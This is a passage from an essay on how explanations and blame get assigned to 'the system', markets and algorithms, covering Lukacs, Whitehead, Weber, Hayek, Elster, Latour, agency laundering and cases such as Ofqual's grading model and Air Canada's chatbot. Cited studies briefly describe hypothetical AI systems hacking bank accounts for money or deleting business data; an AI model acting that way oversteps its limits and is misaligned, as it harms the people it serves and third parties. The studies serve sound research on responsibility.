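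The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukacs (1923), in *History and Class Consciousness*, extended the idea from prices to most of life under capitalism and made "reification" the usual word for it. A relation between people, he wrote, acquires a "phantom objectivity". In his factory example, managers split a job into small operations and time each one. The figure is at first only an average of what workers happened to do, but managers then turn it into a quota, and the next worker they hire encounters it as a fixed fact about the job. Anything particular to her, such as a sore wrist, now counts as a source of error.

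Lukacs adds that individuals can use the laws of the market to their own advantage but can't change the process by their own activity. One worker can't change her quota, but a thousand workers on strike might, and the managers could change it the same day. People who talk about "the system" often miss the difference between something one worker can't control and something nobody can.

### "Labour" and "technology"

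Scientists also mistake abstractions for concrete things. In *Science and the Modern World*, Alfred North Whitehead (1925) named this the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. He first criticised the assumption in physics that nature consists of bits of matter, each simply located at one place at one instant. Later in the book he criticised the political economy of the early nineteenth century. An economist estimating the price of cloth can ignore everything about the weavers except their hours and wages. Because the calculation works, he keeps using it, and eventually it seems to him that the mill really contains "labour" rather than weavers. Whitehead thought this habit had dehumanised industry, because employers came to see workmen as "mere hands, drawn from the pool of labour".

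He thought well-chosen abstractions made science successful, and he didn't want anyone to give them up. The danger is forgetting what they leave out. "The unemployment rate" is a good abstraction for forecasting the cost of benefits, but it doesn't show whether welders from a closed shipyard can retrain as nurses.

The historian Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, explained how people came to describe another abstraction, "technology", as something that acts. For most of its history the word meant a field of study, and people who wanted to talk about machines said "machinery" or "the mechanic arts". Railways made those words inadequate. A locomotive is a machine, but a railway also needs tracks and signals, a company with a lot of capital, trained staff, engineering knowledge, and rules about track gauges and time zones. Americans began using "technology" to cover all of this around 1900, but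 the word became popular only in the 1930s.

The word "technology" now refers to a whole arrangement, such as a railway with its investors, managers and officials, but it makes people picture the locomotive. When a writer makes "technology" the subject of an active verb, the machine seems to do what those people did. Leo Marx's example is the textbook claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed Southern farming and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. He objects that this diverts attention from the economic and political relations behind these changes. The dates support him, since large numbers of black Southerners were already moving north during the First World War, and mechanical pickers became common only after the Second. In the 1930s, the federal government began paying landowners to plant less cotton, and landowners then evicted tenants.

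Leo Marx also says that technology as such makes nothing happen. He is right about technology in general, because the word covers every tool and no particular event could follow from all of them, but the claim wouldn't hold for particular machines. A landowner could replace pickers with a machine in 1955 but not in 1905, so a history of the 1950s that mentioned only landowners would leave out part of the cause.

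### Weber's taxpayer, Hayek's tin and Popper's house-buyer

Some critics want an explanation to say why the people involved acted as they did, as well as who they were. Methodological individualism is the view that social events must be explained through the actions and situations of individual people. The encyclopedia entry *Individualism, Methodological* credits the economist Joseph Schumpeter with the name, but the sociologist Max Weber had already given the classic argument for the view.

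Weber held that, in sociology, a state or a company is only a pattern in what individual people do or are likely to do, and that there is no collective personality that acts. He stopped at individuals because sociologists can understand a person's reasons for acting, such as why a clerk stamps a form. A biologist can observe what a cell contributes to a body, but the cell has no reasons to understand. Explaining the clerk's action by what the state needs leaves out the clerk's reasons, which sociologists are best placed to explain. Weber considered such talk of needs useful for a first look at a society, but dangerous when people mistake it for the finished explanation.

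His position allows for more than the slogan "only individuals act" suggests, because individuals act on their ideas about collectives. A taxpayer fills in her return because she believes that the state exists, that its demands are valid, and that officials believe the same. By the same reasoning, if a video maker stops swearing because she thinks the algorithm dislikes it, her belief explains the change even if it is false.

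In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the personification of society. He argued that people who say society treats nurses unjustly imagine somebody who hands out incomes. Incomes in a market economy result from a vast number of separate bargains and are not handed out by anyone, so Hayek thought it meaningless to call them just or unjust. He compared society, as these people describe it, to a god they complain to when things go badly.

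No one hands out incomes in a market, but legislators choose the rules on tax, licensing and unions, and they can often foresee who will earn less. If they keep a rule after its effects have become clear, they are responsible for keeping it.

Hayek himself gave one of the best explanations with a system as the subject. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he imagined that tin becomes scarce, because either a mine has failed or somebody has found a new use for it. Most users of tin never learn which. They see a higher price and use less tin or switch to a substitute. The substitute's price then rises too, so its users also economise. "The price system saved tin" is acceptable by Hayek's own standard, because he could say what each buyer saw and did.

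The philosopher Karl Popper worried instead about what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the belief that people can explain a war, a shortage or mass unemployment by finding out who wanted it. He compared this with Homer's poems, where the gods' plots decide the Trojan War. He agreed that conspiracies happen, but thought that they seldom work out as planned, because other people react. Most social events have no planner. For example, a man who wants to buy a house doesn't want house prices to rise, but he helps push them up by entering the market.

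Popper's warning also applies to some people who try to correct talk about "the algorithm". If they replace "the algorithm wants you angry" with "executives want you angry" without evidence about the executives, they are still attributing the anger to an imaginary planner.

Methodological individualism also had a political use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* notes that supporters often invoked the doctrine to discredit Marx's theory of history, first in the 1950s with Hayek and Popper and again in the 1980s. The main critic in the 1980s was Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist who wanted to rescue what he could of Marx by removing explanations that lacked a mechanism.

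### Does capitalism need unemployment?

Elster objected to claims like "Capitalism needs unemployment". This claim suggests a *functional explanation*, which explains why something exists by the benefit it brings to a larger system. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two famous examples: Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity, and Marx's view that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. Many researchers use "function" much more loosely, as a synonym for "effect", according to Castro and Restrepo in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*. Critics need not object when a sociologist says that unemployment holds down wages, because the dispute is over whether that effect explains the unemployment.

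Elster's opponents often relied on an assumption that AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* calls Merton's principle, after the sociologist Robert Merton. It holds that whenever a practice has benefits that nobody intended or noticed, those benefits can explain the practice. This can't be right as it stands, because many benefits are accidental, like the benefit umbrella sellers get from rain.

Elster (1984), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, set stricter conditions. A benefit Y to a group Z explains a practice X only if:

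1. X causes Y.
2. Y is good for Z.
3. The people who produce X don't intend Y.
4. The members of Z don't recognise that X causes Y.
5. Y keeps X going, through a chain of causes that passes through Z.

The third and fourth conditions separate functional explanations from explanations that cite someone's plan. If employers created unemployment on purpose, their purpose would explain it. Most of the explanation comes from the fifth condition, which people usually leave out.

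To apply the conditions, let X be unemployment, Y the lower wages and greater effort of people who are afraid of losing their jobs, and Z employers. There is fair evidence for the first condition. The economists David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald found in many countries that where local unemployment is a tenth higher, say 5.5% instead of 5%, pay is about 1% lower. The second condition is true only in part, since unemployed people also buy less from employers. The third is usually met, because a company that lays off staff is normally trying to cut its own costs. (A central bank that raises interest rates knowing that some people will lose their jobs is a different case, and its intentions are part of the explanation.)

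The fourth condition is doubtful. In 1943 the economist Michał Kalecki argued that business leaders know that the threat of dismissal loses its force under full employment, and that they oppose governments that try to maintain full employment. If he was right, some unemployment has a political explanation, based on what employers know and lobby for.

For the fifth condition, the best candidate is a model that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. Employers can't watch everyone, so they rely on workers' fear of getting caught slacking and losing their jobs. Losing a job is frightening only if it pays well or if finding another takes a long time. Leaving out unemployment benefit and workers' impatience, the lowest wage at which people will make an effort is

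wage = *e* + (*e* / *q*) × (*b* / *u*),

where *e* is what the effort costs the worker in dollars, *q* is the monthly chance of getting caught when slacking, *b* is the share of jobs that end each month for other reasons, and *u* is the unemployment rate. When unemployment is low, a sacked worker soon finds another job, so employers have to pay more to make the present job worth keeping.

Suppose that *e* is $500 a month, *q* is 10% and *b* is 2%. The formula becomes $500 + $100 / *u*. Suppose also that each worker produces goods worth $2,500 a month.

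| Unemployment | Wage needed | Profit per worker | Total profit per 100 people in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $3,000 | −$500 | −$48,000 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $1,500 | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| 22% | $955 | $1,545 | $120,500 |
| 40% | $750 | $1,750 | $105,000 |

At 10% unemployment, each company can make money by hiring, so companies hire and unemployment falls. At 4%, discipline is weaker and employers' costs are higher, so they lose money on every worker and cut jobs. Unemployment therefore settles at 5%, although nobody is aiming for that figure. This is a feedback loop of the kind Elster asked for. The unemployed can't get work by offering to accept less, because employers know that people on a lower wage would slack off.

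But if employers acted as one agent, they would choose about 22% unemployment, where their total profit is highest. They end up at 5% because each of them gains by hiring until the profit has gone. "Capitalism needs unemployment" is true in this model if it means that companies unable to watch their staff can't all go on hiring until everyone has a job, but not if it means that the economy produces the amount of unemployment that suits employers. Real unemployment also rises and falls for reasons outside the model, such as a collapse in spending.

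Elster also objected to explanations that credit "the system" with patience. Suppose a government limits working hours, which costs employers money. A defender of functional explanation may say that the law serves capitalism in the long run because healthier workers are more productive. Elster replied that anyone can make any policy look useful by choosing the right time scale. Also, if a state survives because it benefits employers, the early losses should weaken it before the later gains arrive. Only something with intentions can accept a loss now for a later gain, so the explanation assumes a conspiracy without evidence of conspirators.

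The long-run recommender system described earlier could trade immediate clicks for later ones only because its engineers had trained it to count later clicks. Anyone who says that the market or "the system" makes the same kind of trade should be able to identify what makes later gains count, as training did for the recommender.

### Knowing that without knowing how

The philosopher G. A. Cohen interpreted Marx as saying that societies keep an economic system, such as feudalism or capitalism, as long as it helps to develop productive forces such as tools and skills. Elster thought that this explained nothing until somebody could show how people's choices brought it about, as The New York Review of Books reports. Cohen defended functional explanation against this demand for a mechanism.

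Cohen replied that we can know *that* something exists because of its benefits before we know *how* the benefits produce it. Naturalists before Darwin didn't know about natural selection, but they had seen so many animals whose bodies suited their way of life that they had good reason to think the usefulness of the features explained them. Similarly, a historian might find that companies in many industries grew whenever, and only when, a larger scale would cut costs. That would be evidence that they grew because size saved money, even if the historian didn't know whether owners had planned the growth or smaller companies had gone bankrupt.

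Elster answered that such a pattern can have another cause. Suppose festivals are more common in villages where they would do most to bring people together. People in those villages may already trust one another, which makes them both more willing to organise a festival and more likely to benefit from it. The benefit would then be real but would not explain why the villages hold festivals. Identifying a mechanism helps to rule out this possibility.

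According to *Can Marxism be rescued?* in the London Review of Books, Cohen eventually agreed that functional explanations of social change were indefensible. He may have conceded too much. His point about Darwin's predecessors is sound, but they could compare thousands of species, and there is only one history of capitalism. Functional explanations are more convincing when there are many similar cases and an obvious way for the unsuccessful ones to disappear. Restaurants near a theatre may serve quickly because slow ones lost the pre-show customers and closed, even if no owner worked this out. *Functional Explanation in Economics* finds unstated arguments of this type throughout economics, including explanations of institutions by their efficiency. Their strength depends on whether less efficient institutions close or copy the others, and governments seldom close.

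### Somebody or other

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted that social causes work only through individual people, but argued that a structure can still explain an event by ensuring that some individual or other brings it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* describes their main example, a rise in crime after a rise in unemployment. We could explain it by listing the people who lost their jobs, felt frustrated and stole, or by saying that unemployment led to crime. The list records what actually happened, but the shorter explanation adds that if those particular people had stayed honest, others would have stolen.

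Suppose 10,000 people in a city lose their jobs, and each independently has a 1% chance of turning to burglary. The expected number of new burglars is 100, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. Nobody can predict who they will be, and talking one of them out of it still leaves about 99. A mayor choosing between a jobs programme and more police will learn more from the unemployment figures than from a complete list of names.

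One way to test whether an explanation can leave out individuals is to imagine different people in the same situation and ask whether the outcome would have been much the same. Christian List and Kai Spiekermann apply this test to the failed climate summit in Copenhagen. They suggest that the summit failed partly because it had so many parties with no common interest, and would have failed with somewhat different delegates too. If it had failed because one delegate insulted another over dinner, the explanation would have to name those delegates.

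Individualists can accept much of this, provided that the structure works through people. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim would not have added that condition. He wrote in 1895 that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts, not in the minds of individuals. By social facts he meant things such as languages, currencies and laws, which each person finds already in place and can't ignore without consequences. For example, a shopper who invents her own word for bread probably won't be able to buy any. Durkheim's most striking evidence was that suicide rates differed consistently between countries and stayed fairly steady from year to year, although different people died each year.

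Steady rates suggest that something common to many people's lives makes a difference, as in the burglary example. They don't show that it affects people independently of what they think and feel, so they don't justify Durkheim's rule against looking for causes there. Durkheim was more careful about functional explanation than his reputation suggests. He told sociologists to look separately for the cause of a practice and the function it serves, because a practice's usefulness doesn't bring it into existence. Elster made much the same point nearly ninety years later.

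The philosopher Sally Haslanger has developed another kind of *structural explanation*, which accounts for what people do by their position in an arrangement that limits their options. In an example she takes from Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give only one A. Mary writes an excellent essay and gets it. Her essay explains why she got the A and Bob didn't, but not why only one student got an A. If every student had written a better essay, there would still have been only one.

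Haslanger's main case is a couple, Larry and Lisa, who have equal abilities and an equal say at home. Where they live, men earn more than women and good childcare costs more than they can afford. When they have a baby, Lisa gives up her job because the family loses less income that way. Her reasons explain her decision, but explaining why so many mothers and so few fathers make the same decision requires facts about pay and childcare. This structural explanation takes the pay gap as given. The gap consists largely of what employers and workers do, so a government that wants to reduce it will have to ask why they do it.

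The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel made the point more bluntly in his reply to Elster. Everyone wants food, but in a slave society a slave gets it only by submitting to his master, however unusual his personality. An individualist can agree, because "slave" and "master" describe the situation of individual people, though her opponent will say that they describe a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the two sides often talk past each other in this way because they disagree about whether roles and rules count as social or individual.

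Explanations can't eliminate social roles such as that of a bank teller. Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out in 1955 that describing what a bank teller does requires mentioning banks, and explaining banks requires mentioning contracts and legal tender. Weber could have accepted this, since he thought that people act on their ideas about institutions. *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism* reports a sensible compromise from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who welcomed Elster's demand that explanations of history be based on individual action but wanted theories of action to include more about people's circumstances.

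### Heavy keys and reluctant scallops

Bruno Latour, whose broad definition of an actor came up earlier, thought that everyone discussed so far left out most of what holds a society together by assuming that machines and other objects don't act. One of his examples is a hotel manager whose guests keep walking off with their room keys. He asks them to leave the keys at the desk, then puts up a sign, but many still forget. When he attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, most guests are glad to hand it in. Latour argued that a sociologist who writes only about rules and guests can't explain this change.

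His colleague Michel Callon took the idea further in a 1986 study of three marine biologists who hoped to farm scallops in St Brieuc Bay, Brittany. The plan depended on scallop larvae attaching themselves to collectors in the water. Callon described the biologists as negotiating with the larvae as well as with the fishermen, and wrote about larvae and fishermen in the same terms.

In *Epistemological Chicken* (1992), the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected that calling scallops actors, as Callon had, handed authority back to the scientists he was supposed to be studying. Sociologists had spent twenty years learning to study how scientists come to accept a claim without assuming that they accept it because it is true. But to report what the scallop larvae did, Callon had to rely on marine biologists, because a sociologist has no expertise in larvae. Collins and Yearley also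 thought that Latour's stories about everyday objects mostly told readers what they already knew, such as that a door with no automatic closer needs somebody to shut it.

Callon and Latour replied that they weren't attributing intentions to scallops. They only refused to decide in advance which parts of an event were due to people and which to things. That is a reasonable rule for an investigator, but Latour's "actor" is close to what most people call a cause. The hotel's metal weight still isn't an agent in the thin sense. If guests started carrying bags so large that they didn't notice the weight, it would stay the same and the manager would have to think of something else.

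The complaint about authority applies better to some software than to door closers. When a company says its algorithm produced a result, and only its staff can inspect the program, outsiders who write about what "the algorithm" did are repeating the company's account. They rely less on that account when they can read the weights or run their own experiment, as researchers have done with X.

### Sentences that pass and sentences that fail

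Combined, these criticisms would set a demanding standard for anyone who makes "the system" the subject of a sentence. The speaker should be able to say what people did, what rules and machines they were dealing with, and whether other people in the same position would have done the same. A speaker who also claims that the result exists because it benefits someone or something should be able to explain how that benefit keeps it going.

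"The ranking rewards replies, so people post more quarrels" can meet this standard. The company's staff set the reward, and users can see which posts do well. If a few users stop quarrelling, others have the same reason to start. The claim could still be false, for example if posts became no calmer after the company stopped rewarding replies, but it is a proper explanation. "Rents rose because the town gained 500 households and no new flats" also meets the standard, although it doesn't name any landlords.

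"The system keeps people in debt because debtors are obedient" fails as an explanation. Debt may well make people less willing to risk a strike, but lenders make loans to earn interest, and they would do so whether or not borrowers went on strike. Until somebody shows that borrowers' obedience leads to more lending, it is a side effect. "Technology is taking us towards a world without privacy" is an even worse explanation, because it doesn't identify a machine, a decision or anything that would count as evidence against it.

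Many ordinary sentences, such as "the system rejected your claim", can't be judged without one more fact. A woman who is told this about her benefits claim should ask whether a different clerk would have approved it. If so, the sentence is a poor explanation, and she should ask for another clerk. If every clerk would have refused, the rules explain the refusal, and she needs to find out which manager set the minimum score for approval.

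## How blame moves to the algorithm and away from people

The manager who set the minimum score at a benefits office can avoid awkward conversations if staff tell applicants that "the system rejected your claim". Rubel, Castro and Pham call this evasion agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. Just as a money launderer mixes illegal cash with a restaurant's takings so that nobody asks where it came from, somebody who launders agency mixes their own decision with the workings of a program, a committee or a market so that nobody asks for their reasons.

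### Laundering a decision

The simplest example has no computer in it. The head of a university department wants to drop a subject. She could do it on her own authority, but the people who teach it would be furious, so she sets up a committee and fills it with colleagues who she knows want to drop it too. When the teachers complain, she says that it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues build their definition from the features of this story:

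1. The head is morally responsible for the curriculum.
2. She makes sure that something else, here the committee, helps to cause the outcome.
3. She presents the committee, openly or by implication, as neutral or reliable.
4. This hides how much of the outcome was her own doing.
5. As a result, she never gives an adequate account of what happened.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Another head of department may dislike the subject just as much and be just as sure how a committee will vote, but appoint one because she thinks colleagues should run the department together. She only has to explain why she appointed it, and she can. Dropping the subject may be the right decision in either department, but laundering the decision is wrong because it deprives colleagues of the chance to question the real reasons.

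The definition doesn't cover some of Uber's methods for keeping drivers on the road. The app tells a driver that she is close to her goal of earning $50, for example, and the company openly says why it does this. But the app also predicts when high demand will push up fares. Suppose a driver goes to Times Square on New Year's Eve because of such a message. Many others do the same, and the extra cars bring the fare back down. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said of its surge pricing: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." The market is part of the explanation, since the number of cars and passengers does affect the fare. But Kalanick's answer leaves out that Uber wrote the pricing rule and sent the message that brought the drivers there.

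Public bodies can also shift blame to an algorithm. Houston's school district dismissed teachers based on scores from EVAAS, a commercial program that estimated each teacher's effect on test results. Those who asked why they had lost their jobs were told only that they were ineffective. Teachers couldn't check the calculation, because it was a trade secret. The district also wouldn't correct individual mistakes, since changing one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for everybody and might alter other teachers' scores. The American Statistical Association had warned that such rankings are unstable even under the best conditions.

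Wisconsin's Supreme Court faced a related problem in 2016, when Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had consulted a computer-generated score of his risk of reoffending. The court let judges consult such scores but required them to support the sentence with independent reasons. Rubel and colleagues think this prevents laundering, because the judge still has to explain the sentence. That seems a little generous, since a judge can read the score first and find the other reasons afterwards, as they themselves point out. Still, the defendant knows who sentenced him and can appeal against the reasons given.

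Companies sometimes say that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when this leaves nobody to blame. Suppose a robotic toy learns its way around a new home and knocks over a toddler. The manufacturer may be right that nobody could have predicted that movement, but it chose to sell a toy heavy enough to hurt a child and, in Rubel and colleagues' version of the story, chose not to test it fully. If it talks only about unpredictability, it is using the gap to hide its responsibility for those choices.

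### The bullet and the pilot

Laundering requires someone to misdirect the audience, but people also blame machines without encouragement. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this habit among four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The others were that large projects have too many contributors for anyone to be clearly at fault, that developers treat bugs as inevitable, and that companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. She compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a death it caused but didn't intend.

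A bullet is a poor model for an AI agent that chooses among several ways to finish a task, but the practical point still holds because nobody can make either one pay compensation. Nissenbaum co-wrote an update of the argument, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). In one of its examples, a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy misses one. The engineers can reply that the program performed as promised, since they expected errors in 6% of cases. This treats the 6% as a natural property of the program, when somebody decided that error rate was acceptable for use on patients.

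Cooper and colleagues add that a manufacturer can also make the user a scapegoat. They mention accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature whose name suggests that the car can drive itself. Elish (2019) had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

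Her best example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. Its angle then became so extreme that the computer classified the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

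The official French report described all of this, but American coverage concentrated on the pilots' confusion. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish found similar coverage of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Headlines blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors, but the designers had given the operators no direct reading of the cooling water level, and managers had put up with a clogging filter for weeks.

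Elish argues from a few well-known accidents, so her work can't show how often operators take the blame. She also includes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and in that case newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months finding the cause by the time the story became public. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

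The person blamed for an automated system's failure sometimes did have a chance to prevent the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car didn't operate while Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down, and federal investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her. They also criticised Uber's weak safety management. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. Vasquez was partly to blame, but she was the only one to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

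### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

An AI system isn't a legal person, so a court can't find it liable, and real verdicts don't show how much jurors blame it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented lawsuits, dividing 100% of the legal fault in each among the victim, the deployer (the company that ran the AI system), the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

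Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check on both lawsuits, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one lawsuit. Participants blamed the AI most often when it had leaked a manuscript (40% of records) or deleted business data (37%), and less often when someone used a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping (16%) or followed a friend's advice to fast on top of an AI diet plan (10%). One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

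Those who blamed the AI didn't necessarily think it had a mind. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel assigned the AI only slightly more of the blame, and the correlations (0.12 and 0.11) were small enough to be due to chance. Correcting people's beliefs about machine minds would therefore probably do little to stop them blaming machines.

Participant P033 shows where the AI's share of the blame can go. In the manuscript lawsuit, an author emails his unpublished novel to a few friends, although his publisher has advised him to consider a view-only link. One friend, an editor, uploads it to a chatbot to get feedback. The company trains the chatbot on users' uploads unless they opt out, and strangers later get long excerpts of the novel from the chatbot. The publisher cancels a $100,000 deal.

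| | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P033's first answer** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone took part of it in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| **P033's second answer** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

P033 had 15 points to reassign and gave none of them to the company, whose share fell by ten points. If each defendant pays only for its own share, the author could claim $30,000 from the company and $45,000 from the editor. If the company had taken over the AI's share, he could have claimed $55,000 from the company and $35,000 from the editor. The difference matters most if the editor has no money.

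Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If everyone should absorb the AI's share in proportion to their own, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records (27%). This excludes two records in which the AI had all the blame, because there were no proportions to preserve. Participant P099 started from the same figures as P033 and ended with 12%, 47% and 41%, which counts as leakage by the first measure but not the second.

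The higher figure depends on a moral view about companies that the researchers describe but don't fully endorse. The lower figure is better evidence that people judge victims and users more harshly once they can't blame the AI. But nobody in the experiment divided the fault a second time with the AI still an option, so some participants may simply have changed their minds on a second reading. The mock jurors also decided without lawyers or discussion. The experiment does show that when people can no longer blame the AI, they don't automatically shift its share of the blame to the company that runs it.

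In the last round, participants learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would determine compensation. Some read about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim with half the fault gets nothing. Few answers crossed a threshold (10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had read about rules without one). One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Averaged over all the rules, the share of final answers that favoured the victim rose by about four percentage points.

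In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants generally saw whoever had chosen the harmful means as the main cause of the harm. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, another group rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. When the AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack, participants rated the human at about 92 and the AI at about 25.

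The researchers then added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger, and in another it had run the tests and ignored the results. Participants rated the company as a major cause in both versions. When the company had skipped the tests, they rated it about as high as the AI that did the hacking. Mentioning the company hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had asked only for money.

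Seeing the AI as a main cause didn't stop people from holding its developer responsible too. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their participants answered different questions. Those who read about the hacking rated each party on a separate scale and could rate all of them highly, while the mock jurors had to make their shares add up to 100. The developer had also plainly neglected its duty in the hacking story, whereas in two of the mock lawsuits the company played no part in causing the harm. Rating causal responsibility is also different from reaching a verdict. People seem willing to blame a company alongside its software when they know what the company did wrong, which agency laundering conceals.

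### A formula, a chatbot and a care estimate

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, ministers cancelled the summer exams. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, formally directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the pattern of grades similar to earlier years as far as possible. Teachers predicted grades and ranked their pupils. Ofqual chose a statistical model that calculated, mainly from each school's past results, how many pupils could receive each grade, then assigned the grades by rank. If a school's record allowed two A grades in a class of twenty, the pupil ranked third couldn't get one, however good her work. For very small classes Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions, which tended to help private schools.

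Nearly 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted, and after protests the government dropped the model within days. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The model had kept grades close to the pattern of earlier years, as Williamson had asked, using the method set out in Ofqual's published report. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had advised holding socially distanced exams and that ministers had decided against it. Ofqual still chose the model, and Johnson's phrase hid both that choice and Williamson's.

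Air Canada denied liability for incorrect information that its website chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but linked to a page that said the opposite. The airline refused his claim. According to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

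Air Canada had also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. That argument would have moved the blame to the customer, much as P033 moved it to the author. The tribunal replied that he had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. People at the airline had chosen to let a chatbot answer such questions, and they hadn't made sure its answers matched the airline's policy.

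The litigation over nH Predict reverses the usual dispute, in which a company blames its algorithm and critics blame the people behind it. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of patients, including that of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that it used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for nursing care, and that managers disciplined staff who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth says that the program only guides care planning and that its medical directors decide on coverage.

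Here the patients say that a machine decided, in order to hold the company liable. In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let those based on the insurance contract proceed. The company had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so replacing them with a program could breach the contract. The court didn't decide whether the allegations are true. If they are, managers had already told reviewers what to conclude, so a reviewer's signature on a refusal is weak evidence of who decided. The explanation would then have to include the program's estimate, the managers who enforced it and the reviewers who complied.

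### When a company answers for its agent

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) use the word "agency" on purpose, to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. Critics who fear that talk of AI agents excuses companies often want to ban the word. The paper rejects a ban and insists that the word shifts no moral responsibility from people to software. It compares companies to employers, who can be liable when an employee causes harm. It also warns that people who assume software can't have agency won't notice when they hand over their own.

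Chan and colleagues are logically right. "The chatbot misled him" is consistent with "Air Canada must pay." In its own argument, Air Canada described the chatbot as its agent, which is normally a reason to hold a company liable, because a business is generally responsible for what its representatives tell customers in the course of their work.

Their example, negligent hiring, is too weak for their argument. An employer who hires a driver without checking his licence is liable for its own carelessness. If a company tested its AI system properly and something still went wrong, that rule wouldn't help the victim. Vicarious liability is a stronger rule because it makes an employer answer for an employee's wrongs at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and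 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, which made the employer liable for the full damages. By the same method, P033's first answer would have given the company 55%.

The employer comparison works best when one identifiable company put the system to work, the harm arose from that work, and the company can pay. It fits Air Canada well, but it fits less well when a user directs one company's model through another company's tool, as at PocketOS, because the user and both companies could each claim that someone else was the employer. Clients also aren't usually liable for what independent contractors do, so a company could try to describe its software as a contractor. The mock jurors show that people don't reliably connect a system's actions to the company responsible, so the law has to make that connection.

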